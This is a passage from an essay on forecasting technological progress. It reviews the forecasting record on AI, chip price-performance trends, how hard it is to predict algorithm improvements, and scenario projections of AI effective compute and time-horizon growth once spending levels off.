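Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, did worst, along with the general public. Experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The scores cover a short period of unusually fast progress, so they are weak evidence that forecasters will keep underestimating it. Most people correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

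Todd blames his errors partly on averaging two trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between it and the old one. He also treated a rise in test scores from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Correcting the second mistake does not remove the uncertainty. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have started the FrontierMath trend from 2%, AI's score before OpenAI's o3 model, or from 24%, its score afterwards. On a logistic scale, where equal distances represent equal gains in ability, repeating the gain from 2% to 40% gives a forecast of 96% by the end of 2026, while repeating the gain from 24% to 40% gives 58%. The first forecast was nearly right, but the forecaster could not have told from the two starting scores which one to use.

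Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right. The ranges for transistor costs above are based on measured errors, unlike most people's ranges, though they look too wide to be useful.

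### Forecasting chips

The trend in chips depends on research effort and factory spending, both of which have had to grow much faster than the economy. The money is available for now because AI companies are paying for new factories. Under Wright's law, their demand should also lower costs, but the rise in flash prices since 2025 shows that demand can exceed supply for a year or two first.

A ten-year forecast of AI chip performance per dollar could reasonably start from any of three estimates. Epoch AI's recent estimate of 49% a year gives a 54-fold gain, and its 2024 estimate of 30% a year at constant precision gives 14-fold. If design improvements ran out and performance per dollar rose only as fast as the logic density on imec's roadmap, the gain would be 2.7-fold. The 14-fold figure seems the most defensible, since most of Nvidia's large gains from shorter number formats cannot be repeated.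 But the evidence supports a range of roughly three- to 50-fold better than any single number.

Forecasters can say more about which technology will come next than about how fast it will improve. Most successors existed for years before they replaced the older technology, so a technology that will dominate in 2036 probably already exists in a laboratory. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* links the poor record of MIT's magazine *Technology Review* in picking breakthroughs to its emphasis on new science, and suggests following technologies that are already improving fast, such as electronic components. By that test, stacked silicon transistors are the best candidate, well ahead of transistors made from two-dimensional materials.

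AI could help with chip design, materials and process control. Research effort has taken a decade to double, so a one-time doubling from AI would equal about ten years of growth in research spending. It would not shorten the time it takes to build a factory, or to run thousands of wafers through it and find out what went wrong.

### Forecasting algorithms

Trend lines are poorly suited to forecasting progress on a single algorithm. Sherry and Thompson's study found an average of 1.44 improvements per algorithm family over roughly 50 years, which implies about a 25% chance of an improvement in any given decade. The best single forecast for a given problem was therefore usually no change, with a small chance of a very large gain. Solver makers publish averages over many problems, which are smoother and easier to extrapolate.

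Progress in algorithms is easier to forecast in one respect, because mathematicians can sometimes prove a limit on how efficiently a problem can be solved. Merge sort, for example, is already within 3% of the proven minimum number of comparisons needed to sort a million items. No equivalent proof exists for transistors. A forecaster should therefore first check whether a problem has a proven limit and how close the best method is to it.

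The historical rate of improvement is probably out of date because it predates the burst of AI results in autumn 2026. AI can speed up algorithm research more directly than chipmaking because new algorithms don't require a factory and software can check many proofs automatically. But few of the new results make programs faster, so a forecast of running times should still start from the past performance of practical solvers.

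### Forecasting AI systems

The growth of AI training compute comes mostly from rising spending, which cannot continue at its present rate for long after 2030. If budgets then stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, by a factor of 1.49 a year instead of 5.

What happens next depends on algorithmic efficiency, which has improved about 2.9-fold a year. The table below multiplies the two rates to get the growth of effective compute, and assumes that time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, go on following effective compute:

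| Situation | Growth in effective compute per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Present trends | 14.5× | 4 months |
| Flat budgets, algorithms improve as now | 4.3× | 8 months |
| Flat budgets, algorithms improve half as fast | 2.5× | 12 months |
| Flat budgets, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 12.5× | 5 months |

The third row is plausible because the gains from better training methods have depended on growing compute. The last row is based on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has run about twice as fast since October 2025, and on the assumptions that AI causes all of the speed-up and that the speed-up applies only to algorithms. In that case, AI-assisted research would almost make up for the end of spending growth. METR's range is 1.3 to three times, so the effect could be anything from a modest help to a further acceleration.

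These calculations leave out new methods, such as reasoning models, which were able to grow quickly because they took little compute to train at first. Forecasters could spot the next such method early by looking for techniques that already work in small experiments and use only a few per cent of the computing budget. Spending is easier to follow, since Amazon, Alphabet and Meta announce their capital budgets at the start of each year, well before the models they fund appear.
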